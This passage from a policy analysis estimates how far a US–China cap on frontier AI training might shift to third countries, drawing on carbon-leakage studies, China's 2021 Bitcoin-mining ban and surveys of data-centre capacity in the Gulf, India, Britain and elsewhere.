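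$V$ is the hardest input to estimate because the limit itself changes it. Once the leading developers have stopped, any company that continues would soon have the best model in the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that better models bring customers, revenue and better tools for building the next model. But a company whose rivals have all stopped is under less pressure to spend billions on staying ahead. If the limit also closes the American and Chinese markets to forbidden models, $V$ falls further. A developer that expects superintelligence within a few years would put $V$ so high that only a $q$ close to 1 would deter it.

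### American developers, Chinese developers and cloud providers

American laboratories have the most to lose. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in early 2026. If being stopped cost such a company four years of revenue at that rate, $L$ would be $100 billion. Even if the company already had a site abroad, a move under a one-year limit would pay only if the forbidden training brought in about $3.6 billion a month, which is more than its entire monthly revenue. Under a ten-year limit, the figure would be about $360 million a month, which is less implausible.

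All of that assumes the limit binds American companies wherever they train. If it covered only training in the United States, $q$ would be close to zero and the size of $L$ would not matter. A laboratory with a site abroad would need to gain only $17 million a month to justify using it during a one-year limit. Whether American laboratories moved their training would therefore probably depend mainly on whether the limit covered their sites abroad.

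Chinese laboratories can move sooner because they already rent chips abroad, so their $B$ is close to zero. They would pay perhaps $1 billion for the run and build nothing. Washington could do less to punish them than to punish an American company, because they do less business in the United States, but Beijing could punish them heavily, since their founders, staff and main market are in China. Whether they train abroad therefore depends mostly on how seriously China enforces its side of the limit and how well the United States can see who rents its chips.

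Cloud providers own many of the sites that companies moving training abroad would need, but they have little reason to take part because their capacity sells out anyway. If a provider could charge 20% extra to host a forbidden run on 130 megawatts for three months, it would gain about $156 million. If it risked losing $10 billion through fines or refused licences for new chips, it should turn the customer away once the chance of being caught passed 1.5%. Amazon or Microsoft could lose far more. A local operator with one data centre and its own supply of chips risks much less, so it is the more likely host.

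### The leakage rate

The share of the forbidden training that moves abroad gives a measure of how well the limit works:

$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{extra training above the cap in third countries}}{\text{training above the cap forgone in the US and China}}$$

Both amounts are in FLOP. If American and Chinese developers gave up twenty runs of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP each, and one run of that size took place in a host state as a result, the rate would be 5%.

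Economists have long estimated the same ratio for climate policy, where a carbon price in one group of countries can push steel or cement production into others. Branger and Quirion's 2014 meta-analysis of 25 modelling studies found leakage of 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. When the countries with the carbon price also charged for the carbon in their imports, the mean fell to 6%. That charge resembles a ban on selling forbidden models in the United States and China, though a model is harder to stop at a border than steel.

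Studies of what companies actually did have found smaller effects. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article that criticizes the case for loosening AI rules, cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. These findings are partly due to low carbon prices and free permits for industries exposed to foreign competition, so they are weak evidence of what a severe rule would do.

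A training cap is more severe than a carbon price, which adds to the cost of a tonne of steel but which most producers pay and carry on. A company under a cap can't pay to continue, so by moving abroad it keeps the whole value of the forbidden run. That points to more leakage than the carbon studies found. Other differences point to less. Thousands of firms make steel and cement, and many already have plants abroad, while only a handful of developers can carry out a frontier run, and they do it on chips that governments can trace.

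Much of the leakage in the carbon models comes from prices. When some countries burn less coal, coal gets cheaper and others burn more. A training limit could likewise free up chips and make them cheaper for everyone else to rent. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which suggests that other customers would rent many of those chips.

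The analogy fails when we interpret the leakage rate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate policy with 5% leakage has achieved 95% of its aim. The danger from AI may depend on the single most capable model, and anyone who has its weights can copy them for almost nothing. One forbidden run in a host state could therefore defeat the purpose of the limit even if the limit prevented nineteen others. It would be sensible to report the size of the largest run abroad alongside the rate.

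### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, a computing industry it had dominated, is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make trillions of guesses a second, and whoever guesses correctly earns new bitcoin. The total speed of all the machines is called the hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks where it is using location data from several mining pools, the groups through which miners share their earnings.

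| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The ban came in June 2021, between the second and third of these dates. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) shows that China's share had been falling for well over a year by then, so part of the shift abroad had other causes or came in anticipation of the crackdown.

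World hashrate, the total computing power used for Bitcoin mining, fell by 38% in June 2021. This was about China's share at the time, and Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, took it as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped together. Hashrate recovered by 20% over July and August as some of the machines started up overseas. By late December, about six months after the fall, it was almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a new record, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

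Some of the recovery took place in China, whose reported share of mining jumped from zero in August to 22% in September. So many hidden sites could hardly have been built in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many miners never stopped. They had probably disguised their location by routing their connections through other countries, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese relays. Germany and Ireland also have sizeable shares in the data, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either. The underground miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites.

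Some host countries later lost part of the mining they had gained. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked in October 2021. Then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered operators. Russia's hashrate fell by about a third between August and January, possibly because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

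The leakage rate was lower than the nearly 100% you would get by counting the whole recovery as leakage. Mining that continued secretly in China was evasion at home, and American miners were already expanding quickly before the ban. Bitcoin also has an unusual feature that encourages leakage. About every two weeks, the system adjusts the difficulty of the guesses so that it pays out coins at a roughly fixed rate however many machines are mining. A few weeks after Chinese miners switched off, it made the guesses much easier, so each remaining machine earned more coins.

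Cryptocurrency-mining machines are far easier to move than a frontier training run. Each works almost independently and needs only a modest internet connection, so an owner can ship a few hundred in containers to any shed with cheap electricity, and a power cut loses only the hours of mining it interrupts. A training cluster has to keep tens of thousands of chips working as one machine for months, which requires fast cabling between them, liquid cooling, 130 megawatts in one place and specialist staff. Unlike a miner, an AI developer also has a secret model to protect and customers it could lose, and its advanced chips may need an American licence before they can be sent to the host country.

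A frontier developer that had to build abroad would need years to move, compared with months for the Chinese miners, and it couldn't hide a site that large from satellites. The lower the cap, the more a developer's move would resemble the miners'. A thousand H100s are enough to break the MIRI ceiling, and a determined operator could put them in the kind of building the miners used. Renting is faster than the miners' move, because the chips are already in place and only the work has to move.

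### The industry's warnings

AI companies have warned for years that regulation will drive development abroad. Gilad Abiri of Peking University's School of Transnational Law collects many of these warnings in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. By Abiri's account, OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development to places with little oversight. In a submission on British copyright law the same year, OpenAI said that companies choose where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. The lobby group Tech Nation told a parliamentary committee that 43% of the British founders it surveyed were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

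Abiri thinks such claims are mostly wrong and serve the companies making them. Following the law professor Anu Bradford, Abiri attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less to digital regulation. Good rules can even attract investment. British financial firms that joined a scheme to test new products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise any. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more resources and fixed deadlines, its median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9.

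Abiri also argues that China offers no escape from oversight, since it has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The security review those rules require delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri admits that badly designed rules are costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

For ordinary regulation, Abiri's argument is stronger. A survey showing that founders are considering a move is weak evidence that they will go. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules proved too strict, and the company still operates there. The findings on data centres also support Abiri. If a year's delay costs a company more than doubling its electricity bill would, few companies will abandon a working site to avoid paperwork.

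But nearly all of Abiri's evidence concerns rules that allow an activity under certain conditions. A drug company that passes its review can sell the drug, and the firms in the British scheme could then offer their products. A training cap would forbid the largest runs altogether, so even a well-designed cap would give no advantage to the developers it stopped. When China banned cryptocurrency mining, many miners left the country.

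The companies' case would also be weaker if the limit bound China too. Their warnings are mostly about China overtaking the United States, and The Brussels Times calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap". Under a joint limit, a developer could no longer argue that the work would move to China, and would have to name a third country with enough chips and power to take it over.

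Abiri's article also gives supporters of a limit a reason to worry. Abiri argues that no country can keep a lead for long because AI capabilities spread quickly. On a popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in thirteen months. Published research, falling costs and engineers who changed jobs helped close the gap. The same factors would help developers in third countries, who would not need to persuade anyone to relocate.

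## What the Gulf, India, the United Kingdom and other hosts could offer

Training above the cap in a third country requires chips running there. The run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP described above takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. With current Nvidia chips, that requires roughly 130 megawatts in one place, all available to one customer.

By 2028, a host could add only capacity that builders have more or less started already. At the construction times given earlier, a data centre approved in December 2026 would reach full capacity between late 2029 and mid-2031. Most announced capacity therefore matters only if the limit lasts a long time.

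Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced gigawatt-scale plans in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 gigawatts. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade.

Some rankings seem to count planned capacity as if it were already running. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with 6.4 gigawatts of AI clusters and 23.1 million H100-equivalents, more than half the American total. Clusters of that size would use 56 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year at full load. According to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), all the data centres in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025, or an average of about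 340 megawatts.

Epoch AI's estimates are a better guide to what is running, because they are based on satellite images and permits. They cover 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling. The five largest are all in the United States. The only foreign sites Epoch AI names are in Malaysia.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the most ambitious plans of any host. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

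Only the first 200 megawatts are close to opening. An executive at a state-owned AI company said in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that work had never stopped and that this part was almost finished. But The National reported in late October that progress on the first phase was unclear and that everything after it was still only planned.

Chip deliveries are even harder to determine, because the companies and governments publish approvals more readily than shipments. The table counts a GB300, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, as 2.5 H100s, the same as a GB200.

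| Buyer | US permission | H100-equivalents | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, all buyers | Up to 500,000 chips a year under the 2025 deal | 1.25 million a year | See below |
| G42 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, November 2025 | 87,500 | First batch by May 2026, number unpublished |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Licences from the Biden administration | About 7,000 | In place by November 2025 |
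| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, November 2025 | 87,500 | First shipment around the end of 2025, number unpublished |

Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports the approvals for G42 and Humain, both of which depend on the companies meeting security and reporting requirements. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* gives the annual ceiling. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery on 8 May, and Gulf News' *Al Otaiba* reports that he expected more in the following months.

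Microsoft's stock is smaller than Fortune's (2025) figure of more than 21,000 Nvidia chips suggests. Microsoft's own announcement counted them as equivalents of the A100, an older chip with about a third of the H100's speed.

If all 35,000 of G42's approved chips have arrived, they could complete the run in about five and a half months. A full 200-megawatt site would hold around 100,000 GB300s and need less than two months. So the UAE lacks chips for the run more than it lacks buildings. The deal allows for far more chips. Fortune (2025) reported that G42 alone might eventually buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, enough for six to nine such runs at once.

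G42's right to buy those chips has an expiry date. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that the UAE was in Country Groups D:3 and D:4 of the American export rules, which cover chemical, biological and missile technology. On 10 July BIS moved it from those groups to A:5, a group of favoured partners. A report from May 2026 had wrongly put the UAE in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. The difference matters for companies too, because BIS's headquarters test for advanced chips covers every company based in a D:5 country.

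The upgrade did not free AI chips by itself, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless every recipient is on a list of approved buyers. The list includes

- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies,
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027,
- eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Anthropic.

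G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by that April date or apply again. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and early in 2026 it agreed to build a monitoring system so US officials could check who was using its clusters.

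This reduces the risk of leakage under a strict limit. An American-owned G42 would fall under a headquarters test, and the monitoring system could detect a forbidden run as easily as it could detect a Chinese customer. But the arrangement would also make it easier for Washington to be lenient. If the limit covered only American soil, US companies would have a large site in a friendly country with licence-free chips, and China would have no access to the monitoring data.

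The UAE has little reason to want a limit. It hopes AI will replace some of its oil income, and the South China Morning Post reports that it plans to export language models to markets that American services neglect. But it has tied itself closely to Washington. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the July upgrade, cited Emirati support for American military operations. Hosting a training run that the US had promised to prevent would put the UAE's chip supply and its relationship with Washington at risk.

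Electricity supply would not prevent a single training run, because a 200-megawatt site uses only about 1% of the electricity that the country consumed in 2025. The full campus would use about 25%, so it needs new power plants. The National describes two. One is a $6.1 billion project that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply a steady gigawatt from 2027. The other is a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, built to supply data centres. State-backed companies plan the plants, the power lines and much of the demand together, which avoids the years that American developers can spend waiting for a grid connection.

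### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The war that began in February 2026 has made the Gulf a much riskier host. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host US forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

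Stargate UAE has not been damaged so far, but Iran's armed forces singled it out in April by releasing a video with a map of the supposed site. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which American troops use and Iran has targeted during the war. A former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned in October that data centres across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

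Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result. Instead of one campus, the remaining four gigawatts would probably go to a network of sites around the country, some underground, with air defences and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the UAE's five gigawatts across several sites would protect the cloud business better than it would protect frontier training. A cloud company can move customers from a damaged site to another, but a large training run works best with its chips close together. The first phase would still be big enough for the 160,000-H100 run. A run ten times larger would need 1.3 gigawatts, and the UAE might no longer have a single site of that size, even after finishing all five gigawatts.

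The attacks also change the costs of a move. A missile would destroy the hardware but not necessarily months of work, because a developer can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere. A 10% chance of losing $3.9 billion of IT equipment is an expected loss of $390 million, more than the $270 million it costs to own the site for 90 days. Insurers and lenders presumably make similar calculations.

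### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is a year or two behind the UAE. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain received its first Nvidia shipment around the end of 2025, according to Arabian Business. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that the company now sells cloud services on Nvidia and AMD systems inside the kingdom.

Humain's latest Nvidia order is modest, covering up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). About 6,000 of the chips were due in the last quarter of 2026. If each is worth 2.5 H100s, that batch would need more than two and a half years to complete the training run. The other 21,000 are next-generation chips that arrive from mid-2027. For the whole order to match 160,000 H100s, each of these newer chips would have to match nearly seven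 H100s. Humain has also set aside 50 megawatts of the order for an American customer. Neither Humain nor The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) identified that customer.

Humain's targets are far larger, at 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The Nvidia order would meet 5% of the 2027 target. Chips from AMD and others will supply some of the rest, but the target looks hard to reach given the state of construction at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea where Humain and the local company DataVolt are developing a large campus. Builders broke ground there in September 2026. The first phase is designed for 360 megawatts, of which 100 are under construction, and the first capacity should open in the last quarter of 2027.

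If Oxagon is built on that schedule, Saudi Arabia could probably host the training run by the end of 2028. DataVolt will own and operate the site, so a clause that covered only American operators would not apply to it. The first foreign customer, the cloud company Nebius, has a preliminary agreement for half of the initial 100 megawatts. A developer that wanted 130 megawatts would have to outbid Nebius or wait for the rest of the phase.

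Washington would still have to approve the chip exports. Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, for which BIS enforces the licence requirement, and it hasn't been given the exemptions that the UAE received in July. Saudi Arabia has more reason than the UAE to stay on good terms with both parties to a limit, because China is its largest trading partner. It is also within range of Iranian missiles, though Oxagon is on the far side of the country from Iran.

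### India

India has many engineers and a large domestic market but few AI chips. By late 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission had made about 38,000 processors available to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. These processors are of several types and belong to many providers. Even if they all matched an H100 and were in one building, they would supply less than a quarter of what the run needs.

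The announced sites are much bigger:

- Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel.
- Reliance, the conglomerate that Mukesh Ambani runs, is building a multi-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Ambani said in February 2026 that more than 120 megawatts would open in the second half of the year.
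- Tata Consultancy Services plans to build 100 megawatts for OpenAI, with an option to expand to a gigawatt.

Jamnagar is the most interesting of these for leakage, because Reliance is Indian and has its own money, land and power. If 120 megawatts open on time and Reliance fills them with GB300s, the site would have almost enough computing power for the run. American companies would control the computing power at Visakhapatnam and in the OpenAI project, so a headquarters test would cover both.

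India also offers foreign cloud companies an unusually generous tax break. Ordinarily, a foreign company with servers in India risks having the authorities treat those servers as a taxable branch and tax part of its worldwide profit. The budget of February 2026 exempted foreign companies until 2047 on cloud services they sell outside India from Indian data centres. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual. If the data centre belongs to a related company, that company can declare a profit of 15% on its costs and avoid a dispute over how much it charges the foreign company.

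Such a tax break suits a developer that wants to train in India and sell elsewhere. But taxes matter less to that developer than delay, and the big American cloud providers, which benefit most from the tax break, are unlikely to host a forbidden run. The tax break is more likely to bring ordinary data centres to India, and someone could later use them for forbidden training.

India still gets most of its electricity from coal and has been adding solar capacity faster than the lines to carry it, so a developer that needs steady power has to pay for storage or backup plants. Large conglomerates can build these themselves. Physical risk is also higher in Gujarat than in most of India because the state borders Pakistan, and India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025.

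India can buy American chips fairly freely. According to the Federal Register, as of July 2026 BIS enforced its licence requirement only for certain country groups, the UAE, and companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau. India is in the favoured group that the UAE has just joined. But India has no comparable domestic chip, so its supply depends on American policy not changing.

India's AI guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles, and India has long disliked arms control designed by other powers. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that the treaty let only five countries have nuclear weapons. It could object to a US–China limit for the same reason, even though the limit would bind the two strongest countries first. Of the hosts planning gigawatt-scale data centers, India may be the most willing to let its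 own companies go ahead with frontier training.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has many of the researchers a frontier developer would need but very little of the hardware. Its best-known public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, and would take about seven years to complete the run. TRG Datacenters puts the country's total at 120,000 H100-equivalents and 99 megawatts, but that probably includes clusters not yet built in 2025.

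OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025. It was to start with up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and might grow to 31,000. In April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. Even at full size, it would have supplied only about half the computing power for the run. Nscale also plans a site in Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 GB300s for Microsoft. These could finish the run in a little over eight months if Microsoft used them for nothing else.

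High electricity prices are the usual explanation for Britain's slow start. Industrial users paid about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2023, roughly four times the American price. Electricity for a 90-day training run at 130 megawatts would cost about £55 million more in Britain than in the United States. A developer determined to escape a limit could easily pay that, since the site itself costs billions. But over the fifteen or twenty years that a data centre normally operates, the extra cost would reach several billion pounds, which is why companies hesitate to build one in Britain.

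The queue for grid connections is a more serious obstacle. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, said in early 2026 that around 140 proposed data centres were seeking about 50 gigawatts, more than Britain's peak demand. Many of these projects are speculative, but they delay the real ones.

The government has responded by creating AI growth zones, where it promises faster planning decisions and priority for grid connections. It named Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first in January 2025 and later added zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. In November 2025 it promised electricity discounts from 2027 for data centres in zones where the grid has spare power, of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At that rate, a 130-megawatt site running all year would save about £27 million, which would close only about an eighth of the price gap with the United States.

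Britain would be an unlikely refuge from an American limit. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration that China, India and France supported. The two countries signed a technology partnership later that year, although Washington suspended talks on it in December over trade disputes. Britain also takes the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than most hosts. It held the first AI safety summit in 2023 and runs the AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release. Britain would probably help enforce a limit if Washington asked. It might also agree to let American companies keep training there if Washington wanted that, but it could offer them very little computing power.

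### Seven other hosts

The table compares seven more countries. "Announced" includes projects under construction, and the dates are the developers' own.

| Host | Running | Announced | Power and physical risk | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, 473 MW of IT power, and DayOne Kempas | Several sites of hundreds of megawatts | Pressure on water and the grid in Johor | Trades heavily with both powers |
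| Japan | Smaller clusters | SoftBank's 150 MW site in Sakai, due in 2026 | Imported fuel, earthquakes | US ally, light AI law |
| South Korea | Smaller clusters | 3 GW and 1 GW sites, 260,000 Nvidia chips | Congested grid near Seoul, North Korean missiles | US ally, AI law in force since January 2026 |
| France | Smaller clusters | Campuses of 1 GW and 1.4 GW | Surplus nuclear power | EU AI Act, wants independence from US technology |
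| Norway | Smaller clusters | 230 MW in Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 | Cheap hydropower, cold climate | NATO member, follows most EU market rules |
| Canada | Smaller clusters | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW sites | Alberta rations grid connections for large users until 2028 | Close to the US, strained by tariffs |
| Brazil | Smaller clusters | 1.5 GW and 1 GW sites | Mostly renewable power, weak transmission in places | Member of the BRICS group with China |

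Malaysia stands out for DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in the southern state of Johor. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it the fifth-largest AI data centre in the world by power, though Meta's Prometheus has since overtaken it. If the site used only H100s, the run would take between a third and two-thirds of its power, and newer chips would need less. A customer would still have to secure that much capacity, which existing tenants have presumably rented.

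Malaysia is harder to supervise than the UAE because of its operator, DayOne, which has its headquarters in Singapore and began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. A clause covering American operators would not apply to DayOne, and one covering Chinese operators would apply only if Beijing still counted the company as Chinese. Chips sent to Malaysia may also end up elsewhere. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that a server rack shipped to Malaysia by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte turned up in Shanghai, though how it got there is unconfirmed. Such a rack holds 72 chips, and the run would need nearly 900 racks, but the case suggests that officials in Malaysia do not always know where the chips are.

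Norway could be the next candidate. The site in Narvik could finish the run in under two months if its developers have met their target of 100,000 chips and those chips are GB300s. Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker are building it, so it has no American operator. It does have an American customer, Microsoft, which in September 2025 signed a $6.2 billion contract for capacity there. A new developer would have to find out how much capacity is left.

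The 260,000 Nvidia chips announced for South Korea in October 2025 could be equivalent to 650,000 H100s, enough for four runs at once, but they will arrive over several years and be divided among five buyers. Naver, an internet company, will get the most, with 60,000 chips, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents if all are GB300-class. That is slightly too few for a 90-day run, and none of the five buyers could complete a run much faster without borrowing chips from the others.

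Capacity in France and Brazil depends mainly on campuses that haven't been built yet. A 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, partly funded by the Emirati investment fund MGX, should begin operating in 2028. French politicians would welcome a chance to catch up with the United States, but France has to apply the EU AI Act, which already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. In Brazil, the American-owned company Scala proposed a five-gigawatt campus in 2024 to meet demand that the US grid couldn't, according to the Institute for Progress.

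### Which hosts could carry the run

American consent matters because a host may need a licence to import the chips, and the company that owns or rents them may answer to the US government. Chips already in a non-American data centre avoid both problems until they need replacing. The table combines these points with the capacity figures above. Its 2028 entries are projections that assume developers finish their current projects roughly on time.

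| Host | Now | By the end of 2028 | Need for US consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes, if one customer can get enough of Nusajaya | Yes | Low for chips in place |
| UAE | Perhaps, in five or six months | Yes | High: approved buyers only, and G42's approval ends in April 2027 |
| Norway | Perhaps, if Narvik is on schedule | Yes | Medium: Microsoft has much of the capacity |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Probably | High: licences for chips |
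| India | No | Probably | Medium: low at Jamnagar once it has chips, high at American sites |
| South Korea | No | Probably | Medium: Korean owners, but chips still to arrive |
| France | No | Probably | Medium: chips still to arrive |
| Japan | No | Probably | High in practice, as a close ally |
| Canada | No | Perhaps | High in practice, as a close ally |
| United Kingdom | No | Only over about eight months | High: Microsoft controls the largest planned site |
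| Brazil | No | Perhaps | Medium: chips still to arrive |

A host rated "low" on consent might still not welcome the run. Malaysia's government might well close a site under pressure from both the US and China, which buy a large share of its exports. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could host the run only with American help, so they would pose little danger if the US enforced the limit seriously, but considerable danger if it didn't.

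Which countries could host a run depends heavily on its size. At ten times the size, a developer would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 90 days. Even Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, has slightly fewer, and among the hosts only the UAE's first gigawatt would come close by 2028. At the MIRI ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, probably every country in the table already has enough chips. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine at a British university, could complete such a run in less than six days.

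## Developers already based in third countries

A limit could cause leakage even if no developer moved, because developers already in third countries could keep training larger models after American and Chinese developers had stopped. Only the extra training caused by the limit would count as leakage, such as a run that investors fund because American laboratories can no longer use their money. This distinction matters little for safety, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous whether or not the limit caused its training.

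### How far behind they are

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into one score, the Intelligence Index. It revises the tests often, and Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed. A preview of Mistral's newest model, Large 4, scored 38 on version 4.3.2 but 25 in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, after the firm introduced harder tests. The table therefore uses only version 5.0 scores. The American scores come from Google DeepMind, and Mistral's come from Raschka.

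| Model | Developer's home | Score, version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States (Google) | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States (Anthropic) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States (OpenAI) | 57 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked a preview of Mistral Large 4 first among models from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese models that anyone can download scored higher on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's index, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.

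Points on the index don't convert neatly into months, but a fair guess is that Mistral is about a year behind the United States, and the lag could easily be longer. Its October preview scored slightly above DeepSeek's V4 Pro from August, which got 36 and was well behind the best Chinese models. ChinaTalk put China six to seven months behind the United States. Large 4 is also weakest in the areas that would matter most for automating AI research. In Raschka's breakdown, it scores about 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding and 13 for science.

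Its best result is in hacking. It scored 82% on one end-to-end cybersecurity test, a score Mistral calls the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%, apparently because they refused the tasks. So a developer a year behind the leaders can already offer the most effective model for a dangerous task if safeguards stop the leaders' models from doing it.

The analysis above counts Google DeepMind as American. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it under the United Kingdom, which would give a third country the top model in the table. Whether the limit covers subsidiaries of American companies therefore matters more than anything Mistral is likely to do in the next year.

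### Mistral's rivals

Other third-country developers have released large models, but most have far less computing power. In September, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Horizon, a set of six models with up to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). The table adds figures announced by developers elsewhere, their governments and Nvidia. Several are a year or more old, so some of these developers probably have more computing power by now.

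| Developer | A large model | Computing power | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Large 4, 1 trillion parameters (2026) | 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems announced in 2025 | €1.7 billion round in 2025 |
| MBZUAI, UAE | K2 Horizon, 375 billion (2026) | Unpublished | Abu Dhabi government |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | A.X K1, 519 billion (2025) | Parent group to receive up to 50,000 Nvidia chips | Large telecoms company |
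| Sarvam, India | Sarvam-105B, 105 billion (2026) | 4,096 H100s from the IndiaAI Mission | $41 million round in 2023 |
| Cohere, Canada | Command A, 111 billion (2025) | Data centre run by the American company CoreWeave | $500 million round in 2025 |
| AI21 Labs, Israel | Jamba 1.5 Large, 398 billion (2024) | Unpublished | $208 million round in 2023 |

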